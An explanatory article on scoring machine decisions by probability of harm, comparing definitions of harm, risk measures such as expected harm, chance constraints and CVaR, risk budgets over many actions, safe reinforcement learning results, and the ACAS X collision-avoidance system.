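# Scoring Machine Decisions by Probability of Harm, and the Problem of Rare Catastrophes

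## What does it mean to score a decision by its probability of harm?

To score a decision by its probability of harm, a person or machine estimates how likely each possible action is to cause a specified harm, then rejects the risky actions or counts the risk against them. Self-driving cars, medical dosing software and the checks that screen an AI agent's commands before they run can all work this way. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act similarly bases a system's high-risk label on "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence", as quoted in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022).

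Suppose a delivery cart reaches a road and lists two possible actions, crossing now or waiting for a gap. For each action, it estimates the *probability of harm*, which is the chance that taking the action in this situation leads to a bad outcome specified beforehand, here a collision. The estimates are 1 in 10,000 for crossing now and 1 in 10 million for waiting. The cart then multiplies each probability by the outcome's *severity*, which is how bad the outcome would be on a stated scale such as money or lives. If a collision costs 50,000 euros, the *expected harm* is 5 euros for crossing now and half a cent for waiting. Crossing now saves perhaps forty cents' worth of time, so the cart waits.

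With several possible bad outcomes, the expected harm of an action is the sum over all of them:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

where each p is the probability of one outcome and each s is its severity. The cart used this sum by setting it against the benefit of the action. A cruder option is a *guardrail*, a check that blocks any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold, whatever the action is worth. (There are other rules, some of which give the worst outcomes more weight than expected harm does.)

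All of this takes for granted that "probability" and "harm" have clear meanings, and both words need work.

### Frequency and degree of belief

Probability has two common readings. It can be a long-run frequency, which is the share of cases in a long series of similar trials in which the event happens, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is in the event given what they know. Only a degree of belief applies directly to something that happens once, so the frequency reading is awkward for a machine that has to score one particular action. The cart crosses this road, in this rain, with this van approaching, only once. To give a frequency, someone has to decide which other crossings count as similar, and the number changes depending on whether they count all crossings, only those in the rain, or only those with a van in view.

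A machine's estimate for a single action is a degree of belief, though in a thin sense. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from its internal model. If the model gives an event a probability of 0.8 under some decision, the system is 80% confident that the decision will lead to the event. They note that "credence" or "subjective probability" might be better words, and they make no claim about what goes on inside the system; the model only has to track how it behaves. On this definition, a probability calculated from a million recorded crossings is still a belief, because it concerns a new crossing that is not in the records.

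Frequencies matter again when someone asks whether the belief is any good. Bellot and colleagues call a system *grounded* in an environment if its probabilities for the effects of every decision match the effects that really occur there. (A weaker and more familiar test is calibration, which asks whether events given 10% happen about one time in ten.)

A system that is grounded in one setting may not be grounded in the next. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that has learned the exact effects of two treatments in one population, where blood pressure also influences the result. The system then treats patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two different internal models fit the original population equally well, but for the new patients one gives the two treatments success rates of 20% and 80%, and the other gives 80% and 40%. The better treatment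 therefore depends on which model is right, and the original data cannot settle that. Bellot and colleagues also argue that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone how much harm a system expects its own actions to do. That seems a decent reason to have the machine report its estimates, although they would still need checking.

### Defining the harm

The simplest definition of harm is a yes-or-no event, such as a cart hitting something, a patient dying, or an agent deleting a database. These events are easy to count, and a guardrail needs nothing more. But "collision" covers both a scratched bumper and a death. Defining harm as a loss on a scale fixes this by giving each outcome its own severity. Both definitions depend only on what happened after the action, not on what would have happened without it.

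*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a case where that omission matters. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 20% of patients dead, so neither counting deaths nor using a scale that measures losses in lives can distinguish them. Yet doctors systematically favour treatment 1, according to the paper.

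Their explanation is that harm is a comparison. Pick a *default action*, here giving no treatment. For each patient, compare how well off the patient ends up with how well off the default would have left them, and count only the shortfalls:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the patient (1 for survival and 0 for death). Treatment 1 scores zero, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are allergic to it and would have recovered untreated, which is 20% × 50% = 10% of them. Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, and prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. For treatment 1 that is 30 − 0 percentage points, and for treatment 2 it is 40 − 10. The totals are equal, so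 a machine that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also defines harm by comparison, but it compares the outcome with a *default utility*, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Something can count as a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. For example, if a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him, both intuitively and under this definition.

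*Quantifying Harm*, by the same three authors, applies this to the two treatments, with a cure as the default. All the deaths under treatment 2 now count, since the drug killed those patients before the disease could, so the harm is 20%. For treatment 1, the harm is the share of patients who die but would have survived on treatment 2, which is 20% × 80% = 16%. By the same reasoning, withholding treatment has a harm of 46%, because half of all patients die untreated and at least one of the two drugs would have saved 92% of those.

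| Measure | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Harm compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Harm with a cure as the default, all options compared | 16% | 20% | 46% |

Each side thinks the other's numbers are wrong. Beckers and colleagues object to the zero in the last column of the middle row, because it means a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody and would score better than one that gave treatment 2. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and need not be the right choice. If withholding treatment is compared with treatment 1 instead, it harms 30% of patients. They also propose subtracting harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from expected utility, rather than minimising harm alone. With the numbers above, treatment 2 still beats no treatment unless that weight is more than 3. They object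 in turn that the 16% attributes harm to a drug that never leaves any patient worse off than no drug would. In ordinary medical language, those patients got a less effective treatment.

On that last point, they seem right about how people talk about the side effects of medicines. The rival figure is closer to a measure of missed opportunity, which may be what a patient's family cares about when a better drug was available. A guardrail's threshold has no meaning until someone has defined harm. With a threshold of 15%, the guardrail blocks both treatments if harm means death, passes both under the definition in the table's middle row, and blocks both under the one in the bottom row. With a threshold of 5%, the middle row's definition lets treatment 1 through and blocks treatment 2.

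The choice of default can also matter more than the probability. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kills (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery scores better for any p below one half. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of p/2, so a machine that minimises expected harm refuses the surgery however small p is.

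Even the list of possible actions can change the verdict. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Because the car is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, it doesn't alert him. It steers into a fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. If the fence and the collision were the only options, the manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says he could have swerved to safety. If alerting him was also an option, and he is right, the car still harmed him but the manufacturer loses that defense. The definition can't resolve the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which actions to count as possible.

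Comparative harm also can't be determined from outcome data alone. A trial can show that 80% of patients survive on treatment 2 and 50% survive untreated, but it can't show the same patient both treated and untreated. Those survival rates are compatible with treatment 2 harming anywhere from none of the patients to 20% of them. The figure of 10% comes from assuming that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered naturally. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they need a causal model for this, and they think it is worth the effort. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, they could cut harm by 90% by giving up 2% of the largest achievable treatment effect. That result also depends on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at no dose, a link that trials can't measure.

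The three definitions often agree about catastrophes, which are outcomes so severe that they can dominate expected harm even when their probability is tiny. If a controller's action causes an explosion at a chemical plant that would have stayed intact had the controller done nothing, the explosion is a yes-or-no event, a loss of known size and a shortfall against the default. The hard part in such cases is estimating the probability.

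### Origins in decision theory and reactor safety

Expected harm is a special case of expected utility, which is the average utility of a decision's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected harm includes only the bad outcomes in that average and reverses the sign. Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing gambles by their expected utility in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to probabilities understood as degrees of belief.

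Nuclear engineers did much to establish the habit of applying this to rare disasters. An official American study of 1957 estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, and put its probability between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion per reactor-year, a ten-thousandfold range. In Britain F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Atomic Energy Authority, argued against looking only at the worst credible accident, because smaller, likelier ones matter too. In 1967 he proposed a limit line that set a maximum acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release. Roughly, an accident with twice the consequences had to be at most half as frequent. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk this line would imply for any individual member of the public.

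Farmer's rule is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and frequency times consequence stays about the same along that line. The same trade-off appears whenever someone weighs a fixed benefit against a possible catastrophe.

### A controller that takes a million actions a day

Consider an automatic controller, perhaps one that switches loads on a power grid. It takes one million actions a day. Each is worth 100 units of benefit, and each has some small probability of setting off a catastrophe that costs 10¹⁰ (ten billion) units. The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which an action's expected harm equals its benefit:

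p × 10¹⁰ = 100, so p = 10⁻⁸

or one in a hundred million. Below that the action is worth taking by the standard of expected harm, and above it the action is not.

| Probability of catastrophe per action | Expected harm per action | Benefit minus expected harm | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 units | +90 units | 1,000 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 units | 0 | 100 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 units | −900 units | 10 days |

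The last column is the frequency reading of the same numbers. At 10⁻⁹ per action, a million actions a day produce a catastrophe about once in 1,000 days, by which time the controller has earned 10¹¹ units and loses a tenth of them. At 10⁻⁷ the catastrophe arrives about every 10 days, after earnings of only 10⁹ units, and costs ten times what the controller has made. (Someone might reasonably refuse to run a machine that causes a disaster every three years, however well it pays. That would be an objection to using expected harm as the rule, and the arithmetic would stand.)

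Severity matters as much as probability here. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10¹¹ units instead of 10¹⁰, the break-even probability falls to 10⁻⁹, and the controller in the top row barely breaks even.

The good controller and the ruinous one differ by about one ten-millionth in their probability of harm per action. Both probabilities round to zero at six decimal places. A guardrail that enforced the break-even point would have its threshold at 10⁻⁸, and its estimates would have to be accurate enough to place an action at 10⁻⁹ below that threshold and an action at 10⁻⁷ above it.

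## Which rule turns an estimated probability of harm into a choice?

The controller described above breaks even under the expected-harm rule when an action has a benefit of 100 units and a 10⁻⁸ chance of losing 10¹⁰ units. Given the same numbers, another common rule permits the action by a wide margin, and a third forbids it if the loss has any probability above zero.

### Five rules and one action

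*Minimising expected harm* means judging each action only by the product of the probability and severity of harm, so a certain loss of 100 units counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing ten billion. Taken literally, the rule favours a controller that never does anything, so designers usually subtract expected harm from benefit, or minimise it only among actions that get the job done.

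A *chance constraint* puts a fixed limit on the probability of a bad event:

P(loss > L) ≤ δ

where L is the largest tolerable loss and δ is the limit. A guardrail is a chance constraint on one action at a time. If δ is 10⁻⁶, the controller's action passes with a factor of 100 to spare, and it would still pass if the catastrophe cost a thousand times as much. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. They think them unsuitable where outcomes vary in cost, because it makes no difference how far a loss goes above L.

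The next rule covers a whole series of actions. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of a machine that acts repeatedly. At each step the machine is in some state, picks an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost to each step and a budget d for the total:

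maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The machine searches for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each state. If one day of the controller's work counts as one run, its million actions have an expected total cost of 10⁸ units. A budget of 10⁸ allows all of them. A budget half that size forces the controller to halve its expected cost, which it can do by dropping the actions that earn the least reward per unit of cost. Many algorithms enforce a budget d by maximising reward − λ × (cost − d), raising λ while the average cost exceeds d. With λ equal to 1 and reward and cost in the same units, this is again benefit minus expected harm, apart from a constant.

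The budget applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed it in some runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which satisfies the constraint, but one run in ten has a cost four times the budget.

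*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures those bad runs directly. It is the average loss over a stated worst fraction α of cases, and its standard form comes from a paper by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev in 2000:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

where q(u) is the loss at quantile u, so q(0.999) is the loss at the 99.9th percentile. In the example with 100 runs, the CVaR over the worst tenth is 100. For the controller's action, the worst 0.1% of cases have a total probability of 0.001. Of that, 10⁻⁸ is catastrophe and the rest is no loss at all, so the CVaR is (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁰) / 0.001 = 100,000 units.

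People sometimes use the percentile q(1 − α) alone, known in finance as *value at risk* (VaR). The controller's loss is zero at the 99.9th percentile. Capping VaR at L is equivalent to a chance constraint, since VaR is at most L exactly when the probability of losing more than L is at most α.

A *worst-case rule* looks only at the largest loss that could happen:

worst-case loss = max(s₁, s₂, …), over all outcomes with p > 0

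If the rule forbids a loss of 10¹⁰, it blocks every action with any chance of catastrophe, whether the probability is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻³⁰. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car built to rule out every crash would stay in the garage. On a power grid, failing to switch a load can cause a blackout just as switching it can, so every option has the same worst case and the rule can't choose between them. The rule is attractive because it needs only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

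This table shows how each figure changes if the catastrophe becomes ten times as costly or ten times as likely.

| Rule | The action as described | Ten times as costly | Ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance constraint, limit 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸, passes | 10⁻⁸, passes | 10⁻⁷, passes |
| Constrained process, expected cost per day | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Loss at the 99.9th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
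| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Worst case | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ |

CVaR adds less than it seems to for a single rare catastrophe, although it looks like the best of these rules. As long as p is smaller than α, the CVaR of a two-outcome action is p × s / α, which is expected harm divided by a constant, so both measures rank such actions in the same order.

The difference shows up when the gamble is compared with more common losses. A certain loss of 100 units has the same expected harm as the gamble, but its CVaR is only 100, and the gamble's is a thousand times higher. If the controller weighed the CVaR of the harm against its benefit, the break-even probability would fall from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹¹. These results depend entirely on the choice of α. With α at 100%, CVaR equals expected harm, and with α at 10⁻⁸ it is already 10¹⁰, the same as the worst case.

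### What a sound risk measure must satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone ask what conditions any such measure should meet. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit from each owner to cover the costs the robot might cause. The measure of risk is the size of the deposit, and they propose six conditions on it:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit must be at least as large (*monotonicity*).
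- A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount (*translation invariance*).
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, as a change of currency would (*positive homogeneity*).
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails (*subadditivity*).
- If the costs of two robots always rise and fall together, there is no discount for running both (*comonotone additivity*).
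- Two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit (*law invariance*).

Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case meet all six conditions. Majumdar and Pavone show that two popular measures don't. One is the mean cost plus the variance. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and one way of steering a robot costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the disturbance, while another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more than the second and sometimes costs less. But its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second because its costs vary less.

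The other is VaR, which fails subadditivity. Suppose one option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a rival costs 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰ with the same probabilities. At the 70th percentile the losses are 2 and 1.99. A robot that minimises VaR at that level accepts a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion to save a hundredth of a unit. CVaR gets this case right. (In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines on market risk from VaR to CVaR.)

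Some conditions on the list are debatable. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the two conditions about combining costs make sense for low-level control, where a humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and aiming its gaze as separate tasks. Positive homogeneity also seems questionable for catastrophes, since a loss twice as large may be more than twice as bad if it bankrupts whoever has to pay.

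Every measure that meets all six conditions is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Each also equals the highest expected harm over some set of probability distributions close to the estimated one. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as estimated. With α at 0.1%, that limit is 1,000 times, and the controller's CVaR of 100,000 is what its expected harm would be if catastrophes were 1,000 times as likely as estimated. CVaR therefore gives some protection against an estimate that is too low, but none if the estimate is zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

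### Limits per action, per day and per lifetime

The VaR of a total loss can exceed the sum of the VaRs of the individual losses, which matters for any machine that acts often. Each of the controller's actions has a VaR of zero at the 99.9th percentile, so the VaRs of a hundred thousand actions also sum to zero. But after about two and a half hours, the chance that at least one action has caused a catastrophe passes 0.1%, and the VaR of the total loss jumps from zero to ten billion.

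The *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, gives the general relation between a limit per action and a limit over many. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

because adding the two probabilities counts the overlap twice, and the overlap can't be negative. Treating "A or B" as one event and adding a third event C gives P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C), and repeating the step n − 1 times gives

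P(at least one of n events) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A million actions in a day, each with a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe, therefore have at most a 1% chance of causing one that day. If the actions are independent, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.995%, so the bound is very close. It loosens as the sum of the probabilities grows. Over a year the sum is 3.65, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The true figure for independent actions is about 97%.

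The chance constraint of 10⁻⁶ per action is much less strict over a whole day. If a controller takes a million actions a day, each exactly at that limit, the daily probability of catastrophe is about 63%. Expected harm doesn't have this problem, because it adds up exactly. If the million actions are equally risky, a limit of 100 units per action is the same as a limit of 10⁸ units per day.

To control the total, a designer can turn the union bound around. Start with a *risk budget* Δ, the largest acceptable probability of any catastrophe over the whole period, and give each step a share δᵢ such that

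δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

If each step's probability stays below its share, the bound guarantees that the total probability over the whole period stays within Δ. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to replace one constraint on an entire plan with a separate constraint on each part, which makes the computation much easier. Suppose the controller's owner accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years. The controller takes 3.65 billion actions in that time, so an equal share is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per action. If each action instead carries the break-even probability of 10⁻⁸, the controller uses up the full 1% on the first day.

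Equal shares are simple but usually wasteful. They give a robot more allowance than it needs in an empty yard and too little at a narrow doorway. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed *risk allocation* in 2008 to avoid this, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the total as a resource to divide among the steps so as to optimise the plan's objective. Choosing the shares and the route together makes the optimisation harder, so several methods simplify it. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) estimates the collision risk at each point along a route and moves unused allowance from points well below their share to points that exceed theirs. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) gives a share of zero to constraints that the chosen route makes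 irrelevant, which leaves more for the others.

Even the best division can overstate the total risk because it relies on the union bound. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that this bound ignores correlation. Suppose a drone flies past a wall in 50 steps, and there is a 1% chance of a strong wind that would put it too close to the wall at every step. The probability of trouble is 1%, but the sum over steps is 50%, so a planner that relies on the bound would take a long, unnecessary detour. But the bound holds whatever the correlations are, so a designer who knows nothing about them can still use it. It errs on the safe side only if the probabilities for the separate steps are right.

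A constrained decision process can also enforce a risk budget. If each catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the process limits the expected number of catastrophes to d. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one catastrophe, so setting d equal to Δ keeps the total risk within budget. The algorithm divides the budget into shares.

CVaR is harder to use when a machine makes decisions step by step. Planning algorithms usually work backwards, because the expected loss of a plan is the loss at the next step plus the expected loss from everything after it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of a whole run can't be broken down this way. They find that the classical remedy, adding a continuous variable to the machine's state, tends to leave the machine with few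 rewards to learn from along the way, and they propose a version that provides a reward at every step.

A machine that judges plans by CVaR can also change its verdict for no good reason, rejecting a plan that it is certain to approve a moment later. Suppose a coin toss leads to situation A or situation B, and a plan is acceptable if its CVaR, the average loss over the worst two-thirds of cases, is at most zero. In A the loss is 10, −10 or −10 with equal probability, so the worst two-thirds average zero. In B the loss is always zero, so the plan is acceptable in both situations. Before the toss, however, the worst four of the six equally likely outcomes are 10, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2.5, so the plan is unacceptable.

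Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example and recommend applying the measure one step at a time, carrying each result back to the step before. This removes the inconsistency but makes the final number hard to interpret. If the controller's actions are independent, the procedure gives 100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10¹¹ units for one day, which equals the loss from ten catastrophes. The CVaR of the day's total loss over the worst 0.1% of days is only about 1.05 × 10¹⁰ units, because most of those days have just one catastrophe.

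### Learning to stay within a tail limit

In *safe reinforcement learning*, a machine learns a policy by trial and error while keeping a safety penalty within a limit. Most methods limit the average penalty. To see what happens in the worst runs, Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms to steer simulated robots to a goal past hazards, with a limit of 25 penalty units per run, and tested each trained policy on 100 new runs. On all three tasks, the average penalty in the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most policies also exceeded the limit on average. One algorithm averaged 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

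Constraining the tail directly didn't help on these tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, including one that penalised CVaR in every state, and the robots stopped doing anything useful before the worst tenth came within budget. When simulated walking robots had to obey a speed limit, however, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget without losing performance, including some that only aimed for a lower average. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful, which would mean that a better risk measure can't help a robot that has no safe way through the hazards. They are cautious about this explanation because the methods succeeded only on walking tasks, and the failures were all in navigation.

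Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report more success with a limit on an extreme quantile of cost. Their method takes the runs with above-average cost and fits a curve to them using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates the tail of a distribution beyond the observed data. It uses the curve to estimate a high quantile, trains the policy to keep that quantile within the cost limit, and gives the rarest samples extra weight in training. In simulated driving and walking tasks, the method stayed within the limit. A standard algorithm that limits average cost earned about as much reward but exceeded the limit on one task.

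Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violations, a stronger claim than their plots support. The plots show average cost, so they don't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit, and the zero-violation theorem also concerns expected cost. The curve was fitted to about 20 samples, which may be enough to make training more cautious but gives very little information about an event that happens once in a thousand runs.

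*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) mainly addresses the problem of small samples, and minimises CVaR instead of constraining it. With 2,000 simulated runs per training step and a CVaR over the worst 0.2%, the usual estimate averages only four runs. Tangri and Calliess (2026) also note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that such estimates become unstable at very tight limits. Davar and colleagues fit a tail curve to a larger set of fairly bad runs and calculate the CVaR from the curve. They tested this on a bank that has sold a stock option and must decide how much of one kind of risk to offset. A brute-force calculation with a million simulated runs put the best proportion at about 60%. Their method got closer to this than the usual estimate did, especially with less data, but neither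 settled on the right answer.

That version could only adjust a few parameters. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended it to neural networks, again with a simulated option and a CVaR over the worst 0.1%. In ordinary markets, the networks trained with and without the tail curve performed almost identically. In the 0.1% of simulated markets where the option cost the bank most, the tail curve cut the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0 and the largest from 114 to 84. This is decent evidence that the curve helps, but the extreme markets came from the same simulator as the training data, so the test didn't include any disaster that the simulator leaves out.

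The controller's problem is harder than any of these. Pérez Mendoza and Godin used up to 400,000 simulated runs for training. If each action had a 10⁻⁸ probability of catastrophe, a sample of 400,000 actions would have a 99.6% chance of containing no catastrophe, and the CVaR calculated from it would then be zero. A tail curve wouldn't help either, because it extrapolates from moderate losses to extreme ones, and the controller's actions cause either no loss or a loss of ten billion.

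## How do working systems produce the estimate?

All the rules above need a probability from some other source. An airliner's collision alarm gets it from a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots move, and does most of the calculation before the flight. An experimental planner for self-driving cars makes a new forecast of where everyone nearby is heading at every time step. One check on an AI coding agent's commands uses a language model's yes or no answer instead of a stated probability.

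### A table solved before take-off

Large passenger aircraft carry a device that warns the pilots of nearby traffic and, when a collision threatens, instructs them to climb or descend. The usual one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), does not use probabilities. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they would soon come too close, it selects the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps them far enough apart, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew followed TCAS, but the other descended on an air traffic controller's orders when TCAS had instructed it to climb, and the logic made no allowance for a crew that did the opposite.

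*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a replacement called ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was developing in a programme led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). ACAS X treats an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with as many as 10 million states. Each state is a combination of positions and velocities, and the actions are the instructions the system can give, including no instruction. The designers supply a probabilistic model of where the aircraft will be a moment later, which covers a wide range of pilot reaction times. They also set a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.

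*Dynamic programming* then finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. The expected cost J of a state s is

J(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the states s′ that could come next. Made-up numbers show how this works. Let a near collision cost 10,000 and an alert cost 1. In state A, just before the aircraft pass each other, the chance of a near collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 100,000 with one. Silence has an expected cost of 10 and an alert costs 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the system should alert. In state B the aircraft are further apart and the chance without an alert is only 1 in 20,000. Silence now costs 0.5, which is less than the price of any alert. With these costs an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 1 in 10,000, which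 is a break-even probability in another form.

One step earlier, suppose the system is in a state that leads to A or B with equal probability if it stays silent. Waiting has an expected cost of (1.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.8, and alerting immediately has an expected cost of at least 1, so the system waits. The real table also delays some alerts this way, which surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be better to find out which one will end up higher before telling either to climb.

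The calculation takes about 10 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system takes sensor readings once a second. Because the readings are noisy, it turns them into a probability distribution over the states the aircraft might be in, then uses that distribution to look up the best action. The pilots hear either an instruction or nothing, and are never told the probability of collision, which exists only inside the expected costs.

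Near mid-air collisions are too rare for radar recordings alone to show how many of them a new system would prevent. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore relied on simulated encounters generated from a statistical model of American airspace, which Lincoln Laboratory had built from a large amount of radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS, and ran simulations of particular airport procedures and of unusually difficult encounters. Their measure of safety is the *risk ratio*:

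risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

This was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, so the new system nearly halved the remaining risk. (Kochenderfer and colleagues give the reduction as 47%. They also mention a 54% improvement in safety, which appears to be the share of that risk still left with ACAS X.) ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, and 56% fewer when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart. It could reduce both risk and alerts because many TCAS alerts are unnecessary. In some situations, more than 80% of them occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision.

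On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS. The designers had left parallel approaches out of the model they used to compute the table, because such approaches bring aircraft close together but are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake.

All these results come from the developers' own simulations in 2012. Testing since then has covered billions of simulated flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts. Regulators now permit the system but don't require it. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told a meeting of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the FAA has approved the standards for ACAS Xa, the version for commercial aeroplanes. European Union law lets larger aircraft carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS,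 FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must already carry TCAS, and that existing ones switch to it. The helicopter version is at an earlier stage, and its draft standard only went out for comment in March 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

Wagner was presenting the investigation of a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. TCAS warned the airliner's crew of traffic about 20 seconds beforehand but issued no instruction to climb or descend, because it withholds those instructions from a descending aircraft below 900 feet. Its designers set that limit to prevent nuisance alerts. ACAS Xa has the same limit, so however good its estimate is, the system can't act on it by issuing such an instruction there. In a simulation of the accident,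 ACAS Xa gave the traffic warning 8 seconds earlier than TCAS had, and when the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

### Scoring each path a car could take

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) has the car plan as it drives, because traffic presents too many different situations to solve in advance. At each time step, the car generates many possible *trajectories*, which are paths with a speed at each point, scores them, and follows the best one until the next step. For each road user, the risk R at any moment is the expected harm p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm if it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

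The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. For each future moment, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The planner calculates how much of that distribution would overlap with the car, given the shapes of both. Geisslinger and colleagues include only the uncertainty in these predictions and ignore errors in the car's sensors and steering.

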